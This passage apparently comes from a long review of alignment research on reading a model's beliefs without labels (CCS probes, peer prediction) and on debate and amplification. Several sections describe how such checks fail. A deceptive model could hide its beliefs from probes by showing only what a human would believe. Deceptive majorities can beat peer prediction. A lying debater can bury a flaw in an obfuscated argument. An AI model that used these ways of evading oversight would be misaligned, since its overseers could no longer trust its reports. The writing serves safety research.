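added up over all the other answers and experts. If A_s raises the expert's probability for A_t from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log₂ 2.5, or 1.3 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −1 bit. An answer that makes no difference scores zero, so vague answers earn little. This resembles mutual predictability in ICM, except that the answers come from separate participants.

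If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, the method guarantees that no participant can expect to gain by lying when everyone else is honest. It also guarantees that no other stable arrangement gives higher rewards, though others may give equal ones. For example, if everyone swapped "true" and "false" and the expert expected it, the answers would predict one another just as well.

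Real models do not share all their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is still nearly the best strategy if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. For a question with four possible answers, moderate differences in belief (the paper's two measures of variation sum to 2), a 95% guarantee and a possible gain from lying of at most 0.1, their formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Most of their experiments used a few participants and one expert, so the results rest more on observation than on the theorem.

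In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well. However, only one of the four models that supplied the answers was told to deceive, so most of the answers were honest.

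The guarantee does not cover collusion, and a deceptive majority can defeat the method. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. This mostly did not happen with a 360-million-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

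The choice of expert matters for ordinary errors too. Scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but with 7 billion parameters the correlation was −0.16. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which requires labels. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The general knowledge result is discouraging because many popular misconceptions are in that area.

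Participants can be perfectly honest and still be wrong. Someone who believes that bats are blind will report that they are, and the report will help to predict the answers of others who believe it. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) may get around this problem by asking people to predict everyone else's answers as well as give their own. Suppose that 60% of people think bats are blind and expect 90% to agree, while the other 40% know that bats can see but expect 70% to say they are blind. The average prediction is that 18% will answer "not blind", but 40% do. The method selects this answer because it is more common than people predicted, even though most people gave the other one. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applies a related idea to language models. The method can beat a majority vote only if enough of the sources know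 the truth and also know that others are likely to get it wrong.

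## Telling a model's belief from other features that fit

A feature for "what a human would say" can be consistent, easy for a probe to read and in agreement with other sources. Collin Burns expected such features in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, and proposed listing every truth-like feature in a model and then working out which one is the model's own belief.

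### Four hypotheses

The proposal depends on four hypotheses about a future model that knows more than people do:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. A search similar to CCS can find all of them.
3. One of them is the model's belief about whether a statement is true.
4. Properties that need no labels can pick out that one.

Burns's reason for the first is that models learn what helps them predict text. Working out whether a statement is true, and whether people think it is, often helps with this, but working out whether Bill Gates in particular would agree rarely does unless the prompt asks. For the second, he suggested finding one feature with a low CCS loss, then another low-loss feature that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

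We can measure the remaining choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two candidates leave 1 bit, eight leave 3 and 1,024 leave 10. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining, and thought that even ten would probably not be very different. He wrote that narrowing the candidates this far might be almost the full problem.

The last step is harder than it looks from the count, because a label only narrows the list if the candidates disagree about the question. A labelled fact about bats might separate the model's belief from popular opinion. But someone would have to know an answer that no biologist knows to separate the belief from the opinion of the best-informed biologist. Burns therefore wanted to settle the last few bits without labels.

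### How long the list might be

The commenter who imagined a model with a separate axis for each fact thought the first hypothesis was far too optimistic. In that example, a direction can point either way along each of d axes, so 2ᵈ directions pass the negation test. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, which would give about 10¹²³³ such directions. Picking one of them would take 4,096 bits, one for each fact.

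Another commenter replied that the number of features cannot grow exponentially with d, because a model's parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. A layer has roughly d² parameters and the optimal number of layers grows with the logarithm of d, which gives a limit of about d² log d. The first commenter answered that the two of them were counting different things, because the first commenter had used "truth-like feature" to mean any direction with a low CCS loss, whether or not the model uses it.

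Both arguments can be right. Burns's hypothesis is about features that the model computes, so the limit from parameters is relevant to it. But a search that uses only the loss cannot distinguish those features from other directions with low loss. The activations themselves impose little limit. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate that the number of features d activations can hold can grow exponentially with d, even if a linear probe must be able to read each one, provided that at most a fixed number are active at once.

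The number of parameters limits how many truth-like features a model can have, but the limit still allows many candidates. A model with 8 billion parameters and one such feature for each would have 8 billion candidates. Identifying one of them would take only 33 bits, because a well-chosen question rules out half of those remaining. The number of candidates is therefore less of a problem than finding questions that separate the model's belief from the features most similar to it.

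Counting directions can also exaggerate the number of rivals, because probes along different directions can give mostly the same answers. Roger's first two CCS probes on UnifiedQA were at right angles to each other, but they were 92% and 91% accurate, so they must have agreed on at least 83% of the questions.

Farquhar and colleagues give a more direct reason to expect many other features that fit. Internet text comes from different political groups, cultures and believers in various superstitions, and a model can predict it better by representing what each of them believes. Robert Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, also doubted that the list of such features would be short. In the post that accompanied their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that some features may appear only with a particular prompt, so a search with one prompt could miss the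 model's belief altogether.

The model might also have no belief to find. A reader of the post argued that a base model learns only to simulate the people who write text, so every feature in it is part of simulating some person. The closest thing to a belief would be an average of human opinion, before the model adjusts it to fit the context. A commenter on Burns's essay made the milder suggestion that a model might represent the worldview of generally accurate authors. Answers read from such a feature could be good on new questions and still repeat a mistake that all those authors share. Burns thought this was probably right by default in many settings, but he expected the truth itself to improve prediction in some, such as a prompt full of correct answers that no person knows.

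### Two tie-breakers

Suppose the list contains only the model's belief and "what a human would say". Burns's first way of choosing between them, which he credits to Beth Barnes, is to use questions that no person can answer. On these questions, the human feature should give a probability near 0.5, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1 if the model knows the answer. The more confident feature is then the belief, and researchers can find it without knowing the answers.

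A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have seen all the relevant evidence. Burns replied that researchers can choose to use only questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

Burns's reply deals with confident people, but a model may also represent characters who are not people. The table gives made-up probabilities for three questions that nobody can answer:

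| Feature | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a human would say | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| The model's belief | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| An all-knowing computer in a novel | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The computer in the novel has an answer to every question, so the method selects its feature, even though that feature contradicts the model's belief on the first question. The method could also select a feature for an ideology that covers every subject. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agents a model simulates need not be human. A very capable model might represent in detail another AI system that contains just as much knowledge.

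The test also needs probabilities that reflect how sure each feature is, which CCS does not provide.

Burns's second tie-breaker is for a feature that confidence cannot distinguish from the model's belief. Suppose the model also represents what a misaligned AI system would say, meaning one that lies to pursue harmful aims, and researchers have found both features but do not know which is which. They can still list the statements on which the two disagree, which are exactly the ones the misaligned system would lie about. Burns guesses that a model simulating a liar has to represent when the liar is lying, because lying takes deliberation. Researchers could train one probe to predict the disagreements from the activations behind the first feature, and another from the activations behind the second. If the first probe is right 95% of the time and the second 70%, the first feature probably represents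 what the misaligned system would say.

This works only if the activations behind the honest answers contain less information about the lies. If the model computes both sets of answers together, the two probes may do equally well. Burns also assumes that the simulated liar is unaware of the test. He thinks this is likely because the model would use the feature whether or not anyone ran the test. He offered both tie-breakers as rough sketches and reported no experiments on either.

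### The human simulator

The SmartVault example of Christiano and colleagues is difficult for both tests. Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. The direct translator gives a probability of 0.02 that the diamond is still in the room. The human simulator gives 0.98, because anyone who watched the footage would be sure the diamond was still there. Both are confident, so the first test cannot distinguish them. The second test checks for signs of deliberate lying, but there may be none, because the simulator only predicts what an honest observer would conclude.

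Burns could identify the right feature using questions about which people have no opinion, then apply it to the vault. This works if the feature tracks the model's belief in both places. But a reporter could give true answers to those questions and give the answer people would give whenever they do have an opinion. It would do as well as an honest reporter on all of Burns's chosen questions, then wrongly report that the fake diamond is real.

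Paul Christiano was not very worried about rivals like the switching reporter, because they are more complicated than a reporter that always tells the truth. He expected a preference for simpler reporters and stricter consistency checks to rule them out, as long as a linear probe can read the truth. He thought these tie-breakers mattered less than how the model stores what it knows.

Another commenter proposed looking for the most consistent feature. If a feature marks both P and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. A model benefits more from removing contradictions from its own beliefs than from a character's, just as people find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to maintain an equally complicated lie. This test goes further than checking negation, and it would count against many fictional or careless characters.

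Farquhar and colleagues describe a feature that would pass a consistency test without being the model's own belief. When an agent considers whether it might be wrong about something, it helps to imagine a world in which it is. The agent may then represent a near copy of itself that holds the opposite view on that point and has adjusted everything else to match. The copy would be about as consistent as the original but would disagree with it on the question researchers want to ask. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that a powerful system's own beliefs would be close to perfectly consistent, because even approximating the right probabilities for many related claims can take an impractical amount of computation.

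### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested how easily existing methods pick up a rival feature instead of the intended one, using models as large as Chinchilla (70 billion parameters). They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In their first test, they added "banana" or "shed" to film reviews at random, as Laurito and colleagues later did. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at identifying positive and negative reviews fell to about 50%. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

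One reader of their post was puzzled, because a probe that detects "banana" should give both texts in a contrast pair the same score. But, as in Laurito and colleagues' example, the effect of the answer word can depend on the added word, so a probe can detect the combination:

| | Text ends in "positive" | Text ends in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Review with "banana" | high score | low score |
| Review with "shed" | low score | high score |

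Each review now has one high and one low score, as the rule requires. Subtracting the group averages does not remove the pattern, because each column already contains equal numbers of high and low scores. A reply to the reader suggested why a model might have a direction for such a combination. If the model represents two yes-or-no features and whether they match, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features as a weighted sum of these three values. If models do this routinely, almost any feature of a question could produce a direction that passes the negation test.

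Real datasets seldom contain random words, but they do contain opinions. In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, then assigned her a random opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether her "positive" or "negative" matched the answer at the end of the text, rather than anything about her beliefs.

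A third experiment had no such words to match. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering examples. She answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate. This is better evidence that an unsupervised probe can follow a character's view, though a probe might also learn to reverse its answers about companies without representing Alice.

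The researchers then looked for the same effect without describing a character. They collected statements that suggested a political position associated with certain mistaken beliefs and expected CCS to find those beliefs, but they found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. The model may have been too weak to detect the pattern, and they could not rule out a bug in their code. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one gave it 75%. They based that confidence on their general argument about simulated agents, since this experiment did not support the hypothesis.

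Farquhar and colleagues also changed the prompt without adding any distraction. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt introduced a careful professor who interprets questions literally. The same instructions without the professor also helped, so the gain did not depend on the character. They argue that a method that reads a model's knowledge should not need such instructions. The instructions may make clear what counts as true, but researchers would still have to choose among prompts without using labels to check which one worked.

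Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that later methods will have the same trouble. New consistency properties might well eliminate "banana", but any agent with a coherent set of beliefs will satisfy the same properties as the model. In the post, they list three results that would change their minds:

- evidence from the model's workings that it stores its own knowledge differently from that of the agents it simulates;
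- an unsupervised loss with a strong argument, based on its logical structure, that it will identify the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has found.

The last is a check on Burns's third hypothesis. Without that check, even a perfect choice from the list could be a choice among simulated characters.

### Models that give wrong answers on cue

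In the Alice experiments, the model represented both Alice's opinion and the review's sentiment, which was the correct answer. The unsupervised methods found the more prominent of the two. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the reviews divided most clearly by Alice's opinion, but within each group they also divided by sentiment. Probes trained on the correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

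Mallen and Belrose ran a more favourable test of whether a model that gives false answers still represents the correct ones. They trained "quirky" models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple probes could recover the correct answers in prompts with "Bob", even for problems harder than those the probes had trained on. The models therefore represented at least some of their knowledge in a form that did not depend on the context.

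This is encouraging for hypothesis 3, but the researchers introduced the errors with light additional training, which may have left the computation of the right answer largely intact. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might store the right answer differently. The correct answers were also ones that people know, so a probe that finds them, rather than the answers Bob's prompts elicit, could still be detecting what a careful person would say. Finding the right direction without labels was also much harder, and EleutherAI got only modest results on the same models.

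### Three challenges

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026, on datasets meant to resemble problems that would arise in practice. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1. The methods included CCS, PCA, bootstrapping (in which a model's earlier answers become examples in its prompt) and easy-to-hard generalisation. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the hard task.

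Their first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. The model read a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem and had to say which was better. The researchers then gave one of the two, chosen at random, an extra feature:

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | a fall of more than 10 points |
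| Extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points |

Part of the fall may not be a mistake in the ordinary sense, since it is reasonable to give some weight to a professor's opinion. But the model was given both solutions, and the opinion was right only half the time. Sorting activations into clusters, which had stopped CCS from picking up a character's opinion in the experiments of Laurito and colleagues, gave little or no improvement here.

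The next datasets contained competing features that occurred naturally. LIAR consists of political statements, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. All the methods mostly predicted leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all of them still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt was about correctness. On comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was only about explicitness. So a clear question does not guarantee that a method will track the answer to it. These results are more worrying than the ones with random words, because nobody had to insert anything into the text.

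The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious code will usually have thousands of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used training sets of ten-command sequences in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. When 99% or 100% were safe, the easy-to-hard probe ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe learns only from the number comparisons, so the proportion of safe sequences cannot affect it.

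The 0.87 may be partly due to how the researchers made the dataset. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and no commands in the malicious ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the weaker model's style. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise the same research in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and note that unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced commands, partly because they picked up features such as length.

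On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the data was balanced. We would expect this if subtracting the group averages also removes the signal for truth. We would expect the same failure when every solution was incorrect, but the probes did as well as on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The arithmetic of the subtraction step therefore cannot fully explain how unbalanced data affects these methods.

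The third challenge was questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. They measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation within the maths:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

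where G stands for the maths scores, P for the political ones, and μ for the average of each. If both sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, the result is 50%. If the averages are equal but the variance is 4 for maths and 0.4 for politics, it is 2/2.2, or 91%. Every method without labels for the maths or politics stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

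The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate the maths from the politics, which adds to the last term in the formula and lowers the result. Bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers correct. This suggests a problem with Burns's first tie-breaker, under which confidence on difficult questions counts as evidence of knowledge, because methods were confident here about questions that had no correct answer. A researcher who applied the tie-breaker to political questions might choose a feature for liberal opinion.

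### Two hopes

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, hoping that at least some had found the truth. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random or the leading directions from PCA, and added them one at a time. If a new probe agreed with the current combination on more than half of the examples, they counted its vote normally, and otherwise they reversed it.

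This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it does not show which feature they share. If most of them respond partly to the professor's opinion, their combined vote will too.

The other remedy was to use labels from an easy task alongside unlabelled examples of the hard one. In one version, a probe minimised a mixture of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. In another, the researchers combined several probes and gave more weight to those that did better on the comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task would count about 20 times as much as one with 0.6, since the ratio of their weights is e^(0.3/0.1). Using both kinds of data is sensible because the unlabelled examples show which features matter in the hard task, and the easy labels help exclude those unrelated to truth.

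Both remedies sometimes helped. On LIAR, when the model was prompted for factual correctness, only combinations of PCA directions tracked correctness more closely than they tracked political leaning. They did not solve the same kind of problem on the news comments, and no method was reliable across all three challenges. Without labels from the hard task, a developer could not tell whether a method had worked.

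Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model itself, or consistency rules more elaborate than those in CCS and bootstrapping. They suggest that rough labels from the model's own answers might help rebalance a dataset, but a prominent rival feature could corrupt those labels too. Their results are strong evidence against trusting the existing methods outside tidy benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the larger collection of properties Burns had in mind, because none of the experiments combined more than a few.

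### Models that hide their beliefs

In all these experiments, the model had no reason to interfere with methods for reading its knowledge. Burns assumes this for his proposal, and says his results do not show whether CCS would work on a model that actively deceives people. Canavan and colleagues also exclude scheming models, which might deliberately interfere with such methods.

A commenter on Burns's essay described a possible case of such interference. A model that understands its situation performs well during training, but when researchers examine it later, its activations contain only what a human simulator would believe. The model's own belief would then not be among the candidates, so no tie-breaker could find it. The commenter considered this close to a worst case, but thought developers would need some check during training to prevent it.

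Such concealment may be hard to maintain. A model that acts on the fact that the diamond is fake has to represent that fact in some form when it acts. But a linear probe might not be able to read that form, or the representation might appear only while the model carries out its plan and not when someone asks it a question. Burns's search assumes that the model evaluates whether the statement it is reading is true, and a deceptive model could break this assumption without erasing any of its knowledge.

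### Training against the test

Similar problems can arise with an honest model if developers use the test as a target. Another commenter said that developers might train a model to score well on the probe, or the model might adjust its own thoughts to influence the score. The commenter considered the first more important, and thought that even a fragile method could remain useful if nobody optimised against it too hard.

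Optimising harder against a probe makes it more likely that a developer will choose a plan that exploits the probe's flaws. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets the highest possible score because of such a flaw. A developer who checks a single plan has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one, but a developer who generates 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and will tend to choose it if they pick the highest score. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans applies about 10 bits of selection, the same number that Burns was willing to leave for his final step. Training usually applies far more, and it can change the activations that the probe reads as well as the plans.

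None of the four kinds of property clearly remains reliable when models are trained to satisfy it. A model can learn to give consistent false answers. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the original report on eliciting latent knowledge warned that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for giving consistent answers, it eventually gave the same final answer to almost every problem. Training could also move information out of the direction that a simple probe reads. Independent sources would stop being independent if developers trained them all to satisfy the same check.

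Burns accepted that his proposal was not robust enough to train against, but this did not bother him much. He thought that reading a cooperative model's beliefs contained much of the difficulty of the full problem and was easier to study. A working method could also give people something like a truthful oracle, which they could use to develop more robust methods. He also had ideas for extending the proposal, though he had thought about them much less. This is a fair defence of the research, but the lack of robustness limits how developers could use such a method. They could use it to check a finished model, but would have to be careful about using its results to decide how to train the next one.

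The commenter who counted 2ᵈ directions suggested a way to use the candidates without choosing between them. For a plan x, look for the most consistent predictor that puts x in a different class from plans that are obviously good:

B(x) = max over predictors f of consistency(f), where f(x) ≠ f(obviously good plans).

If B(x) is high, at least one coherent point of view separates the plan from the good ones, and the developer rejects the plan. In the SmartVault, the human simulator would approve of a fake diamond but the direct translator would not, so B would be high and the developer would reject the plan without needing to know which of the two is the model's belief. The drawback is false alarms, for instance when something would worry people but the model correctly represents it as harmless. The commenter thought this would be acceptable in many applications, and that it might even be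 fairly safe to search for plans with good outcomes and a low B.

The alarm still depends on some of Burns's hypotheses. It may not go off for the fake diamond if the model's belief is not among the predictors. If every direction that passes the negation test counts as a predictor, at least one will flag almost any plan, so the alarm will go off almost every time. The commenter therefore proposed using simplicity or salience to filter out the uninteresting predictors while keeping the one that tracks the truth.

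## Comparison with debate and iterated amplification

Unlike unsupervised methods, which are meant to work without human judgement, debate and iterated amplification are meant to extend it. In both proposals, which date from 2018, AI systems help people evaluate answers that they could not check alone. Both can be restated as consistency conditions like the ones in earlier sections, except that people decide some of the answers.

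### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model on answers that a person reaches with the model's help. The person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model and combines the replies. To compare two designs for a transit system, for instance, the person might ask about costs, usefulness and risks. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly.

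At first the model's replies are random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer unaided. Once it has learned those, the person can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those too. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work and produces most of the training data.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model was given a table that assigned −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits, and it had to find the total for all strings that matched a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗∗. The program replaced the first star with 0 and then with 1, used the model to compute the two smaller totals, and added them. When no stars were left, the program looked up the value in the table.

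Training required about 10,000 calls to the program on this task and between 6,000 and 24,000 on the others. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question and somewhat more training steps, but it shows that a model can learn a difficult task from demonstrations of a much easier step. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that people can break real questions into useful parts. The values in the table were also always correct, whereas human judgements would sometimes be wrong.

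### A rule and its starting points

As a constraint, amplification requires the model's answer to each question to match what a person would conclude from its answers to the subquestions. Take the list 3, 5, 2, 4 and the rule that a list's value is the sum of its halves' values. The true sum fits this rule, but so does the number of items:

| List | Sum | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 2, 4 | 14 | 4 |
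| 3, 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The rule does not determine which column is correct, but a person can settle this by looking at the list that contains only a 3 and saying that its value is 3.

Human answers for all the single items leave just one solution. To prove this, consider lists whose length is a power of two, so that they always halve evenly. Suppose that two systems of answers, f and g, both obey the rule and both match the person's answers for single items. Then they agree on every list of length 1. If they also agree on every list of length m, take any list L of length 2m with halves A and B:

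f(L) = f(A) + f(B) = g(A) + g(B) = g(L).

They therefore agree on every list of length 2m. Since they agree at length 1, they also agree at lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, so f and g are the same.

Amplification starts from human answers for the single items. Without these answers, we could give the items any values, and the rule would extend those values to every longer list. Logic has the same limitation, since it does not determine whether simple statements such as "Bats are blind" are true.

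The proof shows that there is only one solution, but that solution can be false. If the person misreads the 5 as a 6, the only consistent set of answers will give the list a total of 15. Amplification therefore aims at what people would conclude if they worked through a question piece by piece. That may be far better than what anyone would say when asked directly, but it is still a version of "what a human would say", and any mistake in the smallest judgements or in the rule for combining them carries over into the result.

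The proof also relies on every subquestion being smaller than the question it came from. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, finding the first step on the shortest route between two points, the program instead begins by giving the model the same question again. It then compares the reply with an alternative, sometimes a random neighbouring point, and keeps the better one. Without this comparison, the program would only repeat the model's reply, and any answer would satisfy the constraint.

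### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both receive a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose Alice says that the list 3, 5, 2, 4 adds up to 15. She has to give totals for the two halves, and says 8 and 7. Bob challenges the 7. Alice splits it into 2 and 5, and Bob challenges the 5. The judge looks at the last item, sees a 4, and Bob wins. If a total is false and the two smaller totals add up to it, at least one of them must be false, so Bob can keep challenging false totals until he reaches a single item.

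Halving a list of 1,048,576 numbers 20 times leaves one number. The judge checks the addition at each of the 20 steps and then judges one item. If the judge instead picked an item at random, and Alice had misreported only one, the chance of catching her would be less than one in a million. Debate does better because Bob can find the path to the misreported item. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes in a very large range, where the judge only has to test one number at the end.

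"AI safety via debate" also describes the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only a reasonable amount of computation can decide any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect players debate. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Amplification can reach the same class in theory, because a computer can also solve any problem in PSPACE by splitting it into subquestions to a reasonable depth.

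Debate and amplification differ when there are few steps. To find the best of a million holidays, amplification needs about 20 rounds of comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. In a debate, Alice names a holiday and Bob names a better one if he can, so two statements are enough if the judge can compare any two holidays. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification could gain the same advantage if the part that asks subquestions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

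Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only a few pixels, and two players that saw the whole image took turns revealing them. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one:

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest player wins, liar may change the claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
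| Honest player wins, liar must name a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the last row, which looks most impressive, the judge only had to compare two digits, while in the other rows it chose among ten. The middle row is therefore the fairer comparison with random pixels, and it still shows a gain of 11 to 15 percentage points. With four pixels, though, an honest player who moved first won only 51% of the time when the liar could change the claim.

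The players could not lie about the pixels, so the judge could trust every pixel they revealed. But they could reveal only pixels with ink in them, which meant an honest player could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. As a result, a liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8.

### How the judge can go wrong

Human judges would be less reliable than the rule for adding two numbers. Suppose people misread one number in 10,000. They would then misread about 100 numbers in a list of a million. A random check would seldom land on one of these, but a debater who knows where they are can always lead the judge to one. Bob can therefore win even if Alice gives the correct total. The only total that survives every challenge is the sum of the numbers as people read them, including their mistakes, which is also the solution that amplification reaches.

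Irving and colleagues discuss similar worries. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debater may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. A dispute over a long proof might come down to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. A judge can sometimes check such an inference by its form alone, but reasoning outside mathematics often depends on concepts that nobody can reduce to a mechanical check. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote, and they treat whether people are good enough judges as a question for experiments.

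They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend doing so. For example, if Bob argues that two holidays are too different to compare, Alice could win by showing that one has a clear advantage. A good rule for such cases would be valuable, since the unsupervised methods Canavan and colleagues tested did badly at separating questions with definite answers from questions of opinion. But a judge who accepts claims of ignorance too easily will learn nothing from the debates.

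The judge's workload, at least, can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the debate and the input a judge has to read. In their example, a calculation has s simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step Bob named, then three more bits for that step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, the total is 23 bits. They also prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size.

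These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. Real debaters may not be able to.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. He has to pick an interval at random, and Alice divides it further. They repeat this until one number is left, which almost certainly isn't a factor. Bob's chance of winning is no better than that of a judge who checks numbers at random.

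Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with the example of primes in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and note that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments. A liar only needs to know how to break an easy question into hard pieces, and can do this without knowing where the flaw is.

One response is to require more evidence from the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if it can use only efficient strategies. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For example, a programmer would have to document why every part of a large program works, even though the judge might read only one page. This removes much of debate's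 appeal, since debaters were supposed to expand only the disputed part.

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep that advantage by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of having to find the false one, and Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

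In the final round, if Alice says that Bob's probability of 0.7 is too low and the person judges the claim true, Alice gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the person judges it false, she loses 0.7. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his answers about its subclaims. If he gave the claim 0.3 but his later answers imply 0.8, Alice gains 0.5 on average, before any weighting, for having said that 0.3 was too low. She resembles the bettor in a Dutch book, who profits from inconsistent probabilities. But a person's judgement settles the last bet, so consistency alone doesn't stop Alice from profiting.

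This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, can always find probabilities that she cannot exploit by more than a small amount.

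### The price of stability

An honest Alice now faces a difficulty. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim, yet his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. If Alice can show only these small errors, her argument looks much like an obfuscated one.

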